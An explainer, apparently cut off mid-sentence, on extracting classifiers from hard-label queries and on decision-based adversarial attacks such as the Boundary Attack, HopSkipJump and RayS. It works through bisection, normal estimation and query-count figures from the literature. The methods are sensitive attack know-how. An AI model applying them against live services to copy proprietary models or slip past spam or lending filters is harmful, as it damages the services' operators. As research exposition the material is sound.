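# Extracting a classifier's decision boundary from hard labels with synthetic inputs

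## What does a hard label reveal about a classifier?

Model extraction means reconstructing a machine-learning model from its outputs on inputs that an outsider chooses. The models here are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A company that has paid to train a classifier often keeps it on its own servers and lets customers send inputs over the internet. The server may return only the name of the class that the classifier ranks highest, which researchers call a hard label. A hard label does not include a probability or show how close the runner-up was.

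Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, extracted models hosted by Amazon and BigML using the confidence values returned with each answer. Removing those values to leave only the label, which they considered the obvious countermeasure, slowed their attacks but did not stop them. The label-only problem is older than these commercial services. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, trace it to 1991, when Baum used chosen inputs and their labels to learn the functions of networks with up to four neurons.

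The classifier under attack is called the victim, and the attacker cannot see its parameters, the numbers set during training. A query consists of one input sent to the victim and the one label it returns. An attack's efficiency is usually measured by the number of queries it needs, because operators can charge for queries, cap them and log them.

### A loan classifier and its boundary

Suppose a lender's classifier takes two numbers, an applicant's yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars. It computes a score,

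s = 0.2 × income − 0.3 × debt − 4,

and returns "approve" if s is positive and "refuse" if it is not. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 10 gets a score of 3 and an approval. Raise the debt to 25 and the score falls to −1.5, a refusal. At a debt of exactly 20 the score is zero.

When applicants are plotted by income and debt, those with a score of zero form a straight line. This line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie, and the label changes across it. The direction perpendicular to the line is the boundary normal, here 2 units of income to −3 units of debt. The normal shows how the lender trades one feature against the other. An applicant needs another $1,500 of income to offset each extra $1,000 of debt.

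The same idea applies with more classes and more features. With more than two classes, each class has its own score, and the boundary between two classes is the set of inputs where their scores are equal and no other class scores higher. For a small colour photograph made of 3,072 numbers, the boundary is a surface in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A neural network's boundary also bends, so its normal differs from place to place.

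Every input near a clear "dog" is also labeled "dog", whatever changes inside the network. Carlini and colleagues point out that someone who sees only the labels can detect only a crossing from one class to another. Hard labels can therefore reveal at most where the boundaries in the input space lie and which class the classifier assigns to each region.

Which parts of the decision boundary the labels reveal depends on the inputs. A natural sample is an input collected from the world, such as a real applicant's file, and few real files lie close to the boundary. A synthetic input is one that the questioner constructs, such as an invented applicant with an income of exactly 50 and a debt of 19.99.

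### Five levels of access

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorts victim models by how much information they return per query, and Carlini and colleagues later numbered the levels S1 to S5. The differences between levels are easier to see if the lender's classifier has a third label, "refer", which sends the file to a human officer. For one applicant, the classifier computes raw scores, or logits, of 3 for "approve", 1 for "refer" and 0 for "refuse". Softmax, the usual conversion from logits to probabilities, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum.

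| Level | What the victim returns | For this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | The top label only | approve |
| S2 | The top label and its probability | approve, 84.4% |
| S3 | The top k labels with their probabilities (here k = 2) | approve, 84.4%; refer, 11.4% |
| S4 | All labels with their probabilities | approve, 84.4%; refer, 11.4%; refuse, 4.2% |
| S5 | All logits | 3, 1, 0 |

The step from S1 to S2 is already large. If the two-label lender returned the probability p of approval, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) would be exactly the score s. Each answer would then give a linear equation in the three hidden parameters, and three suitable applicants would be enough to find all of them. Tramèr and colleagues used this method on logistic regressions, the type of model the lender uses. With d features, d + 1 random queries are enough with high probability. A hard label gives only an inequality,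 s > 0 or s ≤ 0. For some model types, Tramèr and colleagues' label-only attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as equation solving.

S5 has a further advantage on neural networks. The logits change slope abruptly wherever an internal neuron switches on or off, so a questioner who sees them may be able to detect the switch anywhere in the input space. At S1, the questioner can detect the switch only on the decision boundary, so label-only methods for recovering a network's weights have to look for it there.

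### How much one answer can carry

*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) notes that a label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits. That is 1 bit per query for a lender with two labels, about 3.3 bits for ten classes and just under 10 bits for a thousand. The answers to q queries can form at most K^q different sequences, so q queries can distinguish at most K^q candidate models.

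An answer carries the full log₂ K bits only if all K labels were equally likely given everything learned so far, and it can carry far less. For example, an invented applicant with an income of 500 and no debt will almost surely get the label "approve", so the query reveals very little. Biswas and colleagues therefore warn against reading their figure as an estimate of how many queries a recovery takes.

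A questioner gets near the ceiling by choosing each query based on the last answer. If the lender approves a debt of 0 and refuses a debt of 100 at an income of 50, the tipping point lies somewhere between those debts. A query at 50 halves the range, a query in the middle of the remaining half halves it again, and ten queries narrow it to less than $100. Choosing all the queries in advance would take 1,023 evenly spaced debts for the same precision. Wang and Dughmi (2026) state in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* that, for a threshold on a line, a learner needs a number of random labelled examples proportional to 1/ε to reach an error of ε, but only a number of queries proportional to log(1/ε) if it picks each one by halving. *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2022) gives log(1/ε) as the information-theoretic optimum for most non-trivial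 families of classifier, so cleverer querying can't do much better for them.

Once there are two features, it matters whether the learner may invent inputs. Wang and Dughmi compare a learner who picks adaptively from a pool of natural samples with one who may construct any point. For straight-line boundaries in two dimensions, the pool learner's queries grow in proportion to 1/ε in the worst case, while the constructing learner's grow only as ln(1/ε). They explain the difference with n applicants placed on an outward-bulging curve. For each applicant, some line cuts off that applicant alone, so a learner confined to those n applicants may have to query nearly all of them to find the one labelled differently. A learner who can also query points off the curve can narrow down where the line is. The result assumes noiseless labels and a victim whose boundary is straight.

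Some classifiers are hard to extract even when the attacker can construct any input. If a classifier returns "yes" only on one short interval of a line, binary search cannot begin until a query lands inside that interval, and Wang and Dughmi show that synthetic queries give no exponential improvement in this case. Jagielski and colleagues built neural networks with the same property. On inputs with 256 possible values per feature, a two-layer network of width 12 can return zero on all but one part in 256⁴ of the inputs, and finding that part can take on the order of four billion queries, even at S5. Claims of efficient extraction therefore depend on some assumption that rules out such classifiers.

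### Changing one label, copying the victim, recovering its parameters

People query a classifier for different reasons. The least ambitious is to find an input similar to a given one that gets a different label. For example, a spammer whose message was blocked wants the smallest edit that gets it through, and doesn't need to know how the filter treats other messages.

A more demanding aim is to build a copy, a second model that returns the same labels as the victim. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish thieves, who want to use the copy instead of paying for the original, from attackers on reconnaissance, who want to prepare an attack on the victim using a model on their own machine. A thief may only need the copy to do the job well, while an attacker needs it to repeat the victim's mistakes.

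The most ambitious aim is to recover the classifier's parameters, as far as the labels determine them. Achieving one aim does not guarantee the others. Biswas and colleagues note that a copy can match a classifier on a test set without containing its weights, and that accurately recovered weight directions may not form a useful classifier.

### Accuracy, agreement and functional equivalence

These aims have three measures of success. Task accuracy is the share of inputs that the copy labels correctly. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is the share of inputs from a stated distribution to which the copy and the victim give the same label, right or wrong. Functional equivalence means that the copy and the victim give the same label to every input.

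A copy can be as accurate as the victim and still disagree with it on many inputs. Suppose a lender knows which of 1,000 past borrowers repaid, and the victim and the copy each label 900 of them correctly. If both mislabel the same 100 people, they agree on all 1,000. If they mislabel two separate groups of 100, they disagree on 200 people, and their agreement is 80%. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) reports an example from real data, in which a competing model with an error rate within 1% of the original's reversed the prediction for 17% of individuals.

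A classifier trained to copy another can come to agree with it more while becoming less accurate. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), a student network learned from the outputs of a teacher network with the same architecture. Adding machine-generated images to the student's training set raised its agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy on the test set.

An agreement figure is also hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were tested. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies on data labelled by a victim classifier that sorts small pictures of clothing with about 90% accuracy. The copies agreed with the victim on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures, 67.1% of pictures altered to mislead the victim, and 60.2% of random-pixel images. Giving a copy the victim's starting weights and order of training examples raised these figures only to 93.7%, 73.6% and 65.7%. A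 copy that usually agrees with the victim on ordinary pictures can therefore be a poor guide to where the decision boundary runs elsewhere.

Nobody can confirm full functional equivalence by testing every input, and Jagielski and colleagues show that checking it is NP-hard in general, even with the weights of both networks. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, use a version that experimenters can estimate by sampling. Two classifiers are ε-functionally equivalent under a stated distribution if they return the same label with probability at least 1 − ε. This definition sets a minimum level of agreement, so it depends on the distribution just as agreement does.

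### What labels cannot settle

Some facts about a victim stay hidden however many queries a questioner sends. Suppose the lender divides every parameter by ten, so that the score becomes 0.02 × income − 0.03 × debt − 0.4. The approval probabilities change a great deal, and no label changes:

| Income, debt | Original score and probability of approval | Score divided by ten | Label from both |
|---|---|---|---|
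| 50, 10 | 3.0, or 95.3% | 0.30, or 57.4% | approve |
| 50, 19 | 0.3, or 57.4% | 0.03, or 50.7% | approve |
| 50, 25 | −1.5, or 18.2% | −0.15, or 46.3% | refuse |

A questioner can therefore use labels to recover the parameters 0.2, −0.3 and −4 only as a ratio, 2 : −3 : −40. The questioner can learn that the applicant in the middle row is $1,000 of debt away from a refusal, but can't tell from labels whether the lender's model puts that applicant's chance at 57% or 99%.

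With several classes, adding the same quantity to every logit also doesn't change their order or the hard label, even if the quantity varies with the input. Softmax cancels the added quantity, so the probabilities at S4 don't change either, but rescaling the logits does change them. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that multiplying all logits by one positive number is the only linear adjustment of a classifier's confidence that never changes its hard predictions.

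Papers on parameter recovery allow for these freedoms when they define success. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with a single output, where the label shows only whether that output is above zero. It counts an extraction as complete if the recovered output equals the victim's times a fixed positive constant. For networks with several outputs, Ito and colleagues allow a positive multiplier and an added affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant), both the same for every output.

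Other ambiguities lie inside the network, and better access does not remove them. Most of this research studies ReLU networks, in which each hidden neuron outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. In these networks, an engineer can reorder the neurons in a hidden layer, or double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, without changing any logit. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that an exact copy of the parameters cannot be recovered at any of the five levels, and that the realistic goal is a network that behaves identically to the original.

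Labels also reveal nothing about parts of the victim that do not affect the boundary. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot find the weights of a neuron that does not affect the boundary's shape. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) describes a related problem with persistent neurons, which stay switched on for every input and so never cause the bend that would reveal them. It argues that if a network contains truly persistent neurons, extraction is impossible even with exponentially many queries, and an attacker can only build the best model that the available information allows.

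## How does interpolation between two inputs find the boundary and its direction?

Bisection, the halving search that narrowed down a debt limit in the loan example, works on inputs with any number of features. It needs two inputs, a and b, with different labels. Every point on the straight line between them has the form

x(t) = (1 − t)a + tb,

where t runs from 0 at a to 1 at b. The questioner queries the midpoint, t = 0.5. If it has a's label, it replaces a as one end of the bracket; if not, it replaces b. The ends of the new bracket again have different labels, so the label still changes somewhere between them.

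Take a classifier that returns label 1 if 2x₁ + x₂ > 4 and label 0 otherwise. The point (0, 0) gets label 0 and (4, 4) gets label 1. On the line between them 2x₁ + x₂ equals 12t, so the label changes at t = 1/3, the point (4/3, 4/3). A questioner who sees only labels closes in on it like this:

| Query | t | Input | Label | Bracket afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (2, 2) | 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
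| 2 | 0.25 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | (1.5, 1.5) | 1 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | (1.25, 1.25) | 0 | 0.3125 to 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.34375 | (1.375, 1.375) | 1 | 0.3125 to 0.34375 |
| 6 | 0.328125 | (1.3125, 1.3125) | 0 | 0.328125 to 0.34375 |

Narrowing the bracket to a fraction ε of the line takes about log₂(1/ε) queries, which is 20 for one part in a million and 40 for one part in a trillion. The number of features affects the query count only by changing the length of the line. For images made of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, the longest possible line has length √3,072, or about 55. Searching it to the same absolute precision as a line of length 1 takes six more queries.

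### Finding two inputs with different labels

Someone with no real examples has to generate the first pair of inputs. Carlini and colleagues sample random inputs and use two that the network labels differently. If the classifier has only two labels, one such pair is enough to find any number of boundary points, because any new input has a different label from one member of the pair, and the line between those two inputs must cross the boundary.

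When the features have no upper limit, the questioner can also search outwards from an input, doubling the distance each time. In the example above, (1, 0) and (2, 0) get the same label as (0, 0), and (4, 0) gets the other label.

Pixel values have limits, and random-pixel images may all fall into one class. A questioner who has one image can start from that image. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. When any other label will do, it blends the image with random noise and increases the share of noise until the label changes. The earlier Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2018), also starts from a large change that alters the label and then shrinks it.

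Reaching one particular class is harder. In their experiments on that problem, Chen and colleagues started from a test image that already belonged to the class. Without such an image, the questioner depends on a synthetic input landing in the class by luck.

### Measuring the normal one axis at a time

A boundary point alone does not give the boundary normal. Carlini and colleagues find it with small detours. From a boundary point, step a short distance α along one axis, then bisect along a second axis for the distance β that leads back to the boundary. If the boundary is flat there, the combined move runs along it and is perpendicular to the normal m. So m₁α + m₂β = 0, or

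m₁/m₂ = −β/α.

The paper prints the ratio without the minus sign. In the example, a step of α = 0.1 along the first axis from (4/3, 4/3) raises 2x₁ + x₂ by 0.2, so x₂ has to fall by 0.2 to return to the boundary. With β = −0.2, the ratio −β/α is 2, and the normal is proportional to (2, 1), the classifier's coefficients.

The error in the boundary point must be much smaller than the step. If the questioner stops after the six queries in the table and starts from (1.3125, 1.3125), slightly short of the boundary, the same step gives β = −0.1375 and a ratio of 1.375. With 20 halvings for each search, the ratio is within about 0.0002 of 2.

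For an input with 3,072 features, the questioner picks one axis as the reference and compares the other 3,071 with it. At 40 halvings for each comparison, plus 40 to find the boundary point, I calculate that one normal takes about 123,000 queries. To save time, Carlini and colleagues computed the normals in their experiments symbolically instead of by bisection, which an outsider can't do. A questioner who sees logits needs only roughly one query per axis, because the change in the logits after a small step gives the slope.

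If the label hardly depends on the feature chosen as the reference axis, the questioner may have to move very far along that axis to get back to the boundary, or may never reach it.

Curvature causes a different error. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so the ratio is exact as long as both moves stay on one piece. On a smoothly curved boundary it is only approximate. Take a classifier whose label changes at a circle of radius 1 around the origin. At the boundary point (0.6, 0.8) the true ratio is 0.75, and the detour gives these values:

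| Step α | Measured ratio | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.859 | 0.109 |
| 0.01 | 0.760 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.751 | 0.001 |

A step ten times shorter cuts this error to about a tenth. But any error in β is divided by α, so to get the full benefit the questioner has to bisect a hundred times more finely, which takes about seven more queries per axis.

### Averaging random directions

The axis method reveals nothing about a feature until its turn comes. At 40 queries per axis, 4,000 queries cover only about 100 of the 3,072 features. HopSkipJump, the algorithm that Chen and colleagues built, estimates all the components at once and less exactly. From a boundary point x, it draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B of length 1 and queries a point at a small distance δ in each direction. Let φ be +1 if the query lands on the side with the new label and −1 if it lands on the other side. The estimate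 of the normal is

g = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b.

The sum reverses each direction that leads to the −1 side, so every term points towards the +1 side. The parts of the terms that run along the boundary are equally likely to point either way, so they tend to cancel.

Four queries are enough to show this in the two-feature example. The directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6) return the labels +1, +1, −1 and −1. Reversing the last two directions and averaging all four gives (0.6, 0.2), which is 8 degrees away from the true normal.

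With thousands of features the sideways parts take much longer to cancel. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive an approximation for the expected cosine of the angle between estimate and truth. For a noiseless classifier, an exact boundary point and a flat boundary, it reduces to

cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + π(d − 1)/(2n)),

where d is the number of features and n the number of random directions. For 3,072 features this gives:

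| Random directions queried | Expected cosine | Angle from the true normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 82° |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 65° |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 35° |
| 123,000 | 0.98 | 11° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.998 | 4° |

HopSkipJump begins with 100 directions and uses more in later rounds. An estimate 82 degrees off can still help an attack that takes many steps, because each step makes a little progress on average, but it is of little use for recovering parameters. With the 123,000 queries that random directions need here to get within 11 degrees of the normal, the axis method gives a flat boundary's normal to many digits. Halving a small angle takes four times as many random directions, while the axis method halves its error with one more bisection query per axis.

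### How far from the boundary to probe

The finite number of directions is one source of error in the estimate. Curvature within the radius δ is another. Write S for the hidden margin, meaning the new label's score minus its strongest rival's, so that S is zero on the boundary and its gradient ∇S points along the normal. If L limits how fast that gradient changes from place to place, Chen and colleagues prove that even with unlimited directions the cosine is at least

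1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²).

The guarantee weakens as δ times d grows, so they make δ proportional to 1/d.

A very small radius fails for another reason. Bisection never lands exactly on the boundary, and if δ is small compared with the remaining gap, nearly every probe returns the same label. The average then consists mostly of random directions that never cancelled. To reduce this noise, HopSkipJump subtracts the batch's average label, φ̄, from each label:

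ĝ = (1/(B − 1)) Σ (φ(x + δu_b) − φ̄) u_b.

If all the labels agree, the corrected estimate is zero rather than a random direction. The correction leaves the expected value unchanged. Chen and colleagues show that it lowers the variance when the expected label is more than about 1/√B from zero.

The correction can't recover information that the probes never collected. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula implies that a poorly located boundary point greatly increases the number of queries needed. In d dimensions, a random step of length δ typically moves only about δ/√d towards or away from the boundary. If the point is that far from the boundary, reaching the same accuracy takes 2.7 times as many queries as it would from a point on the boundary. At twice that distance it takes 55 times as many, and at three times the distance about 8,100 times as many.

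HopSkipJump's settings are at the start of that curve. It bisects until the remaining interval is a fraction d^(−3/2) of the line, which takes 18 halvings for 3,072 features, and sets δ to the line's length divided by d. The probes' typical movement then equals the largest gap that bisection can leave. Chen and colleagues tested radii from a hundredth to a hundred times their recommended value on a network that classifies small photographs, and the recommended value gave the highest cosine on average.

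Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the radius by several orders of magnitude, and HopSkipJump's final results hardly changed. However, they also made the bisection coarser as the radius grew, and they measured the size of the final change to the image, not the angular error in the estimated normal. An attack may well tolerate errors in the normal that would ruin parameter recovery.

### Several boundaries on one line

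Bisection finds only one label change, even if the line contains several. Suppose the label runs 0, 1, 0, 1 along the line, with changes at t = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. The first query, at 0.5, returns 0, so the search discards the left half and converges to 0.7. Someone looking for the smallest change to input a would want 0.2. If there are only two changes, both ends have the same label and the search can't begin.

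The questioner can guard against this by first querying points spaced evenly along the line. Nine such queries detect every stretch wider than a tenth of the line. Detecting stretches one-tenth as wide takes about ten times as many queries, so the logarithmic saving disappears for thin stretches.

With more than two labels, the result also depends on which condition the search tests. Between an approved applicant and a refused one there may be a stretch labelled "refer". A search that tests whether each point is still approved then ends at the border between "approve" and "refer", while one that tests whether each point is refused ends at the border between "refer" and "refuse". HopSkipJump uses the first kind of test when any new label will do and the second when it aims for a particular class. Neither search finds a border between "approve" and "refuse", which may not exist on that line.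 The labels at the two ends of the final bracket show which border the search has found.

Near a point where three classes meet, the random-direction method can also combine probes from two borders and return a blend of their normals. Carlini and colleagues omit these points from their description because they are rare.

### Rounding, cropping and resizing

So far the questioner could send any real number, but ordinary image files store each value at one of 256 levels, which limits how close two different inputs can be. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) uses two binary searches to find two images that get different labels and are as close as the format permits. The first search starts from two images with different labels and finds a pair that differs in a single pixel and still gets different labels.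 The second reduces the difference at that pixel to one level. Together they take about 40 queries, depending on the image size.

Rounding therefore causes only modest error in locating the boundary, but more in measuring its normal. If the step is one level, β must also be a whole number of levels, so a true ratio of 0.3 can't be measured. With a step of ten levels, β would be three levels, but the longer step is more likely to leave the flat part of the boundary.

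HopSkipJump's default probes are far too small for such files. On a line of length 1 with 3,072 features, a probe moves each value by about 0.000006, or about 1/670 of a level, and rounding removes nearly all of that change. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues chose a larger radius for their method, which moves each value by about 2.5 levels.

Servers also crop, resize or compress images before classifying them, usually without telling the customer how. If a server crops a 256 × 256 image to its central 224 × 224 pixels, 23% of the pixels have no effect on the label. Shrinking a 1,024 × 1,024 image to 224 × 224 by keeping single pixels and dropping the rest discards 95% of them. The reference axis may then be a discarded pixel, in which case no step along it changes the label. The random-direction method needs queries in proportion to the number of features, so it needs about 21 times as many for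 the 1,024 × 1,024 image as for the 224 × 224 one.

Sitawarin and colleagues measured the damage by attacking a standard photograph classifier with HopSkipJump, with and without knowledge of the preprocessing. The figures are the average size of the image change that the attack ended with, so a smaller figure means a better attack:

| Preprocessing | Attack ignores it | Attack takes it into account |
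|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bilinear (averaging neighbours) | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

The progress of a related attack on the single-pixel resizing and JPEG cases levelled off after around 10,000 queries, and the uninformed version never performed as well as the informed one, even with more queries.

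Someone who knows the classifier's cropping or resizing settings can run the search on images of the size it uses internally, so that every feature can affect the label. This doesn't work for rounding and compression, so Sitawarin and colleagues pass each random probe through their own copy of the preprocessing step and use the change that remains as that probe's direction in the average.

Someone querying the classifier can also find its preprocessing settings from labels alone. The binary searches end with two nearly identical images that have different labels, and almost any disturbance will give them the same label. Sitawarin and colleagues guess a preprocessing step and alter both images in a way that would not affect the labels if the guess were right. They reject the guess if either label changes and accept it if both labels stay the same over repeated trials.

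Each experiment used ten image classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, a company that runs a public library of models. Identifying the resizing took about 49 queries on average when the guesses covered only common settings, and 632 when they covered every size from 200 to 800 pixels. Arbitrary crops took 52 queries and JPEG settings took 70. These counts are far below the 123,000 queries needed to find a normal, but the method works only if the true setting is among the guesses.

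### Wrong or random labels

Bisection never rechecks a label, so one wrong answer can make it miss the boundary. If the first query in the example, at t = 0.5, wrongly returns label 0, the search discards the half that contains the boundary. Every later query correctly returns 1, and the bracket shrinks toward t = 0.5, where the label doesn't change. A mistake late in the search causes a smaller error because the remaining bracket is shorter. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that every label is correct is 36% for a search of 20 queries and 13% for one of 40.

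Label noise affects averaging much less. According to a formula from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, flipping 5% of the labels at random raises the number of directions needed for a given accuracy by 23%, and flipping 10% raises it by 56%. They also tested the two stages together by running HopSkipJump on a classifier of handwritten digits. The median size of the final change to the image, scaled for the number of pixels, rose from 0.006 with clean labels to 0.022 with 5% flipped and 0.036 with 10% flipped. Repeating each query to get three answers and taking the majority reduced these to 0.007 and 0.013, but took about three times as many queries.

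Uniform flips are the simplest kind of noise. A classifier with a random element, whether accidental or added as a defence, is often least reliable near the boundary, where both methods have to query. HopSkipJump became unstable on a classifier that takes a majority vote over random points around each input, so Chen and colleagues had to stop the bisection when the remaining interval was a hundredth of the line's length. Larger probes also help because they reach inputs where the label is more reliable, which is why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues chose their larger radius.

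PopSkipJump replaces bisection with a search that allows for wrong answers. It keeps a probability distribution over the position of the boundary, the noise level and how gradually the label probabilities change along the line. It places each query where the answer should be most informative, and stops when another query would shorten the averaging that follows by less than one query. On the digit classifier, its median stayed at 0.006 with either 5% or 10% of labels flipped, using about 35% more queries than plain HopSkipJump. The search assumes that the probability of the original label follows a single smooth S-shaped curve along the line, so it can also go wrong when the line crosses the boundary several times.

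## What does a search along the boundary reveal about one input?

Bisection finds a boundary point, but rarely the one closest to the starting input. Decision-based attacks, which use only the victim's labels, look for the closest one. The difference between that point and the input is the smallest change that alters the input's label. An input with a small, label-changing edit is called an adversarial example.

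The earlier classifier returns label 1 if 2x₁ + x₂ > 4. Bisection from (0, 0) towards (4, 4) ended at (4/3, 4/3), which is 1.886 from (0, 0). The closest boundary point to (0, 0) is (1.6, 0.8), at a distance of 1.789. The line from (0, 0) to this closest point is perpendicular to the boundary, so finding the point also gives the boundary normal.

These are straight-line distances, which papers call L2. Many papers instead use L∞, which is the largest change to any single feature. The closest point under L∞ is (4/3, 4/3), because reaching it changes each feature by 1.333, while reaching (1.6, 0.8) changes the first feature by 1.6.

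### A random walk along the boundary

The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, starts with an input that the classifier labels differently from the original and moves it towards the original in rounds. Each round first moves the input in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original the same. If the label still differs from the original's, the attack takes a short step straight towards the original and queries the classifier again. It undoes any move that brings back the original label.

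The attack adjusts both step lengths as it goes. On a flat boundary, about half of the sideways moves keep the new label. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much at that scale, and the attack shortens the move. It shortens the inward step in the same way, and the walk ends when that step is almost zero.

On ResNet-50, a standard classifier of photographs, the walk used 1.2 million queries per image on average. DeepFool, an attack with full access to the network, used 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Stopping the walk early avoids most of these queries. In one run, a picture that the network labelled "dalmatian" already looked like a cat to people after about 10,000 queries.

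The walk also worked on two commercial image classifiers hosted by Clarifai, though less well. The mean squared change per pixel value was mostly between 0.001 and 0.01, compared with about 0.0000001 on ResNet-50, and some of the altered images were visibly noisy.

### Distance as a function of direction

A label stays the same under nearly every small change, so it gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, search over directions instead of inputs. For an original input x₀ and a direction θ, they define

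g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖ gets a different label.

The label jumps at the boundary, but g usually changes smoothly as the direction turns. In the two-feature example, starting from (0, 0):

| Direction θ | Distance g(θ) |
|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 4.000 |
| (1, 0) | 2.000 |
| (1, 1) | 1.886 |
| (2, 1) | 1.789 |

The questioner finds the first distance by querying points at regular intervals along the line until the label changes, then bisecting the last interval. Each later direction differs only slightly from the one before, so the search starts from the previous distance and moves in or out by 1% at a time until it brackets the boundary.

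To decide which way to turn, Cheng and colleagues draw a random vector u and compute

ĝ = [g(θ + βu) − g(θ)] / β × u,

with β = 0.005. They average 20 such estimates and turn θ the opposite way. Suppose θ is (1, 1) and u is (1, 0). The distance falls from 1.8856 to 1.8841, so the direction should turn towards the first axis. Because the two distances differ by less than 0.002, the questioner has to measure each one much more finely than that. At 13 queries per distance, which is enough for an error of about 0.00001 here, one averaged estimate takes about 260 queries.

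On ResNet-50, the method reached an average L2 distance of 3.11 after 237,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 3.77 after 261,000. An attack with full access to the network reached 1.94. In the earlier Boundary Attack experiments, the Boundary Attack performed about as well as this full-access attack, but Cheng and colleagues point out that the full-access attack was not tuned for each image in those experiments.

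The method doesn't need the victim to have a gradient. Cheng and colleagues also attacked boosted decision trees, whose scores change in jumps. On handwritten digits, their attack reached an average distance of 0.61 after about 5,000 queries and 0.55 after 32,000.

A successor, Sign-OPT, avoids most of the bisections. It uses only the sign of each change in distance, as Chen and Gu (2020) explain in *RayS*, and a single query is enough to find it. The query tests the point at the old distance along the new direction. If the label there differs from the original input's, the boundary is closer in the new direction.

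### Estimate, step and bisect

HopSkipJump combines the bisection and the averaged normal estimate in a loop. It estimates the normal at a boundary point and steps along it into the region with the new label. It then bisects between that point and the original input, which gives a new boundary point, usually closer to the original.

In round t, the search first tries a step equal to the current distance divided by √t. If the resulting input doesn't have the new label, the search halves the step until it does. The number of random directions grows as 100√t. For a small photograph with 3,072 features, 1,000 queries therefore allow about five rounds, and 20,000 allow a little over forty.

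Chen and colleagues compared it with the two older attacks. The figures are median L2 distances. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes.

| Task | Queries | Boundary Attack | Cheng et al. | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any new label | 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
| | 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, one particular label | 1,000 | 7.83 | 8.21 | 2.53 |
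| | 20,000 | 0.59 | 1.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, any new label | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, one particular label | 1,000 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
| | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump does best in every comparison, but the ranking of the other two methods differs between papers. Here the Boundary Attack beats Cheng and colleagues' method on ImageNet at 20,000 queries, while in Cheng and colleagues' own experiments, which allowed many more queries, the Boundary Attack lost. The two papers used different images, and one reports medians and the other averages, so distances from different papers can be compared only roughly.

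A distance of 0.84 on ImageNet, among the smallest in the table, is a typical change of about half a brightness level per pixel value, so rounding the values to save an ordinary image file could undo it. Making the classifier output a particular class took a change of about seven levels with the same number of queries.

### Searching over signs

An L∞ search can be simpler. If the boundary is flat, the closest point by that measure lies in a direction that changes every feature by the same amount, up or down. RayS, Chen and Gu's attack, searches only these directions, so it chooses a sign for each feature instead of estimating a slope.

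RayS begins with all signs positive and flips them in blocks, first the whole input, then each half, then each quarter and so on. After each flip, it uses one query to test the new direction at the shortest distance found so far. If the classifier returns the original label, the new direction can't give a shorter distance (unless the line crosses the boundary more than once), and RayS drops it. If the label changes, RayS measures the new, shorter distance by bisection.

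In the two-feature example, the input (4, 4) has label 1. Flipping both signs gives the direction (−1, −1), and bisection finds the boundary after each feature has fallen by 2.667. At the same distance, flipping only the first sign back gives (6.667, 1.333), and flipping only the second back gives (1.333, 6.667). Both points still have label 1. These two queries rule out both alternatives, and the search has found the closest boundary point by L∞ distance.

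With thousands of features, RayS can't try every combination of signs. Given enough queries, it reaches a direction that no single sign flip improves, though flipping several signs together might still improve it.

Chen and Gu counted an attack as successful if it changed the label within 10,000 queries without changing any pixel value by more than a set limit. The limit was 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet, where pixel values run from 0 to 1:

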